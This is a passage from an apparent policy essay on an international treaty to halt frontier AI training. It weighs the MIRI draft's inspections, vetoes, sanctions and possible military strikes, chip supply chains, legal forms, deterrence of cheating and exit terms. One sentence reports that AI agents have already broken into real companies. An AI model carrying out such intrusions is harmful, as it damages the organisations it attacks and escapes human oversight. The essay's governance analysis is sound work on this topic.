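Deliberate breaches need a faster response than diplomacy usually provides. Under the MIRI draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, a centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some 40 times the ceiling. The draft partly solves this by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. That requirement may matter more than the later penalties because it stops the training while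 the dispute is being settled.

The MIRI draft's procedure for inspecting suspicious sites is weaker. Members could request an inspection at short notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for this weakness, but an agency that suspects a site may be unable to prove a violation without entering it.

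For serious violations, the draft lists sanctions, then sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Under its terms, members should not regard a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power is unlikely to take that view after a rival bombs its data centre. A penalty that nobody expects to be imposed does not change countries' incentives. Cutting off chip supplies is a more credible threat, and so is resuming one's own training, which a country can do without anyone's permission.

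### Whose consent matters

Miailhe writes that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. He cites no source, so the figures are best treated as rough. If they are about right, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90 percent of capacity, while one without the United States would cover only about 25 percent.

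Even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs the consent of both the United States and China at the start, but that would not be enough for a long halt.

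The countries that make chips matter more to an agreement than their share of computing suggests. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory. If these governments agreed, inspectors could track new chips starting at a few factories. Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because China claims it as its territory. The MIRI draft suggests following the precedent of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

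An agreement would need both the United States and China, but they object to different things. Kratsios told the Security Council that concern about losing control of AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned attempts to preserve a technological monopoly and called for more open-source development, Business Today reports. Washington would probably resist the CIGI proposal because it relies on five institutions. The MIRI draft gives international officials less independence, but it would stop both AI development and the open research that Beijing wants.

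Other countries would need a reason to join. In an interview titled *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg and Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discuss how developed and developing countries see the dangers of AI differently. A government whose main fear is exclusion has little reason to enforce a limit that Washington and Beijing designed for themselves. Guterres has proposed a global fund "to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). Access to models will not be enough by itself, because only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, according to Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

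The CIGI team also mentions a promise by AI companies to give away profits above a certain level, such as 1 percent of world output. One percent is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns, so the promise costs little now. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain between rivals, the promise is easiest to make before anyone knows who will win.

### Legal forms

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, conclude that the industry's warnings require urgent international legal efforts. An agreement could take several forms. A treaty is the firmest commitment, but in the United States it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a political promise alone, as Biden did in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, though a successor can drop it. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary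 majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on US long-range missiles.

The UN Security Council can act faster than a treaty can take effect, because countries don't have to ratify its orders. In 2004 it ordered every country to help keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on dangerous AI models would serve an aim that Washington and Beijing already share, but it is unlikely to restrain either of them, because each has a veto.

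A permanent organization is another possibility. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, compares four designs and argues for one that governments run with help from experts and civil society. Starting with a framework convention can speed up the first agreement, as it did for ozone, but climate negotiators started the same way and got much weaker results.

No treaty can bind a country that refuses to join. The MIRI draft would still permit force against non-members, based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, which on any ordinary reading does not include training a model. Lawyers disagree about how far the article allows force against a future threat.

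### Cheating, incumbents and lost benefits

An agreement can deter cheating without catching every cheat. If the chance of detection were 78 percent, a penalty of about 2.6 would turn the second game into the first. This is reassuring if others can later reverse the advantage a violator gains. It is much less reassuring to someone who believes, as the MIRI team does, that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. But that person should compare the agreement with an open race, in which developers wouldn't have to hide their work.

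A limit on new models would protect the companies that already have large ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the MIRI draft's ceiling. Their owners could keep selling access, while newcomers could not train anything comparable. The draft does not limit the prices they charge. Governments could require access on fair terms or tax the additional profits, but the companies would lobby against both. Two states with permanent vetoes would also be incumbents, which is a reason to decide in advance how other states can join the Council.

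A halt would also delay medical advances. If more advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would mean about six million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths from the start, the halt would have to reduce that chance by about 4 points. The MIRI draft would exempt some specialized systems, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars, which would preserve part of the benefit.

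Restrictions on research would require governments to monitor scientists, and governments could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is more likely to end in tyranny, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is not, the monitoring might threaten freedom without preventing anything worse. Inspecting large data centres is far less intrusive than Bostrom's neck tags and would not require governments to monitor individual researchers.

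### Getting out of a bad agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions when alignment research has had years of success and experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence, but it leaves the details open. Since the Council acts by consensus, one member could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it was behind and benefited from the delay. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed development. The terms that make it harder to cheat by withdrawing also make mistakes harder to correct.

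Automatic expiry has the opposite weakness. As the date approached, each side would prepare to race, and a quarrel at the wrong moment could end the agreement, as with New START. A better design might keep inspections and data exchanges in force indefinitely but let the training limit lapse after a few years unless members renewed it. If the limit lapsed, governments could still see what their rivals were building.

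### Steps worth taking if the alarm is wrong

Even people who doubt that superintelligence is coming have reason to support some of these measures. AI agents have already broken into real companies, so a working incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be useful now. Officials could agree on definitions and hold drills at little expense. The MIRI team's plan for reaching its treaty in stages begins with modest measures, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. The promise would be hard to verify, but neither government would give up much that it could openly defend.

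Research on verification is also worth funding. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly because it cannot see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks could let American companies sell more chips while preventing military use. A few companies could volunteer data centres for trial inspections, and outside experts could try to fool the inspectors. If the methods failed, governments would find out before signing an agreement that relied on them.

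Shared tests for dangerous abilities, legal protection for whistleblowers and better safeguards against the theft of model weights would help with ordinary misconduct too. Officials can also draft treaty terms in advance. The CIGI team warns that governments may adopt badly designed rules in a sudden crisis.

The ceiling on training, the research ban and the forced relocation of chips would impose large losses if the alarm proved mistaken, so they need much stronger evidence of danger or a reliable way to reverse them. A register of data centres falls in between. It would help detect smuggling, but it would also give rivals a list of targets. Governments could begin with centres of more than 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide anyway.
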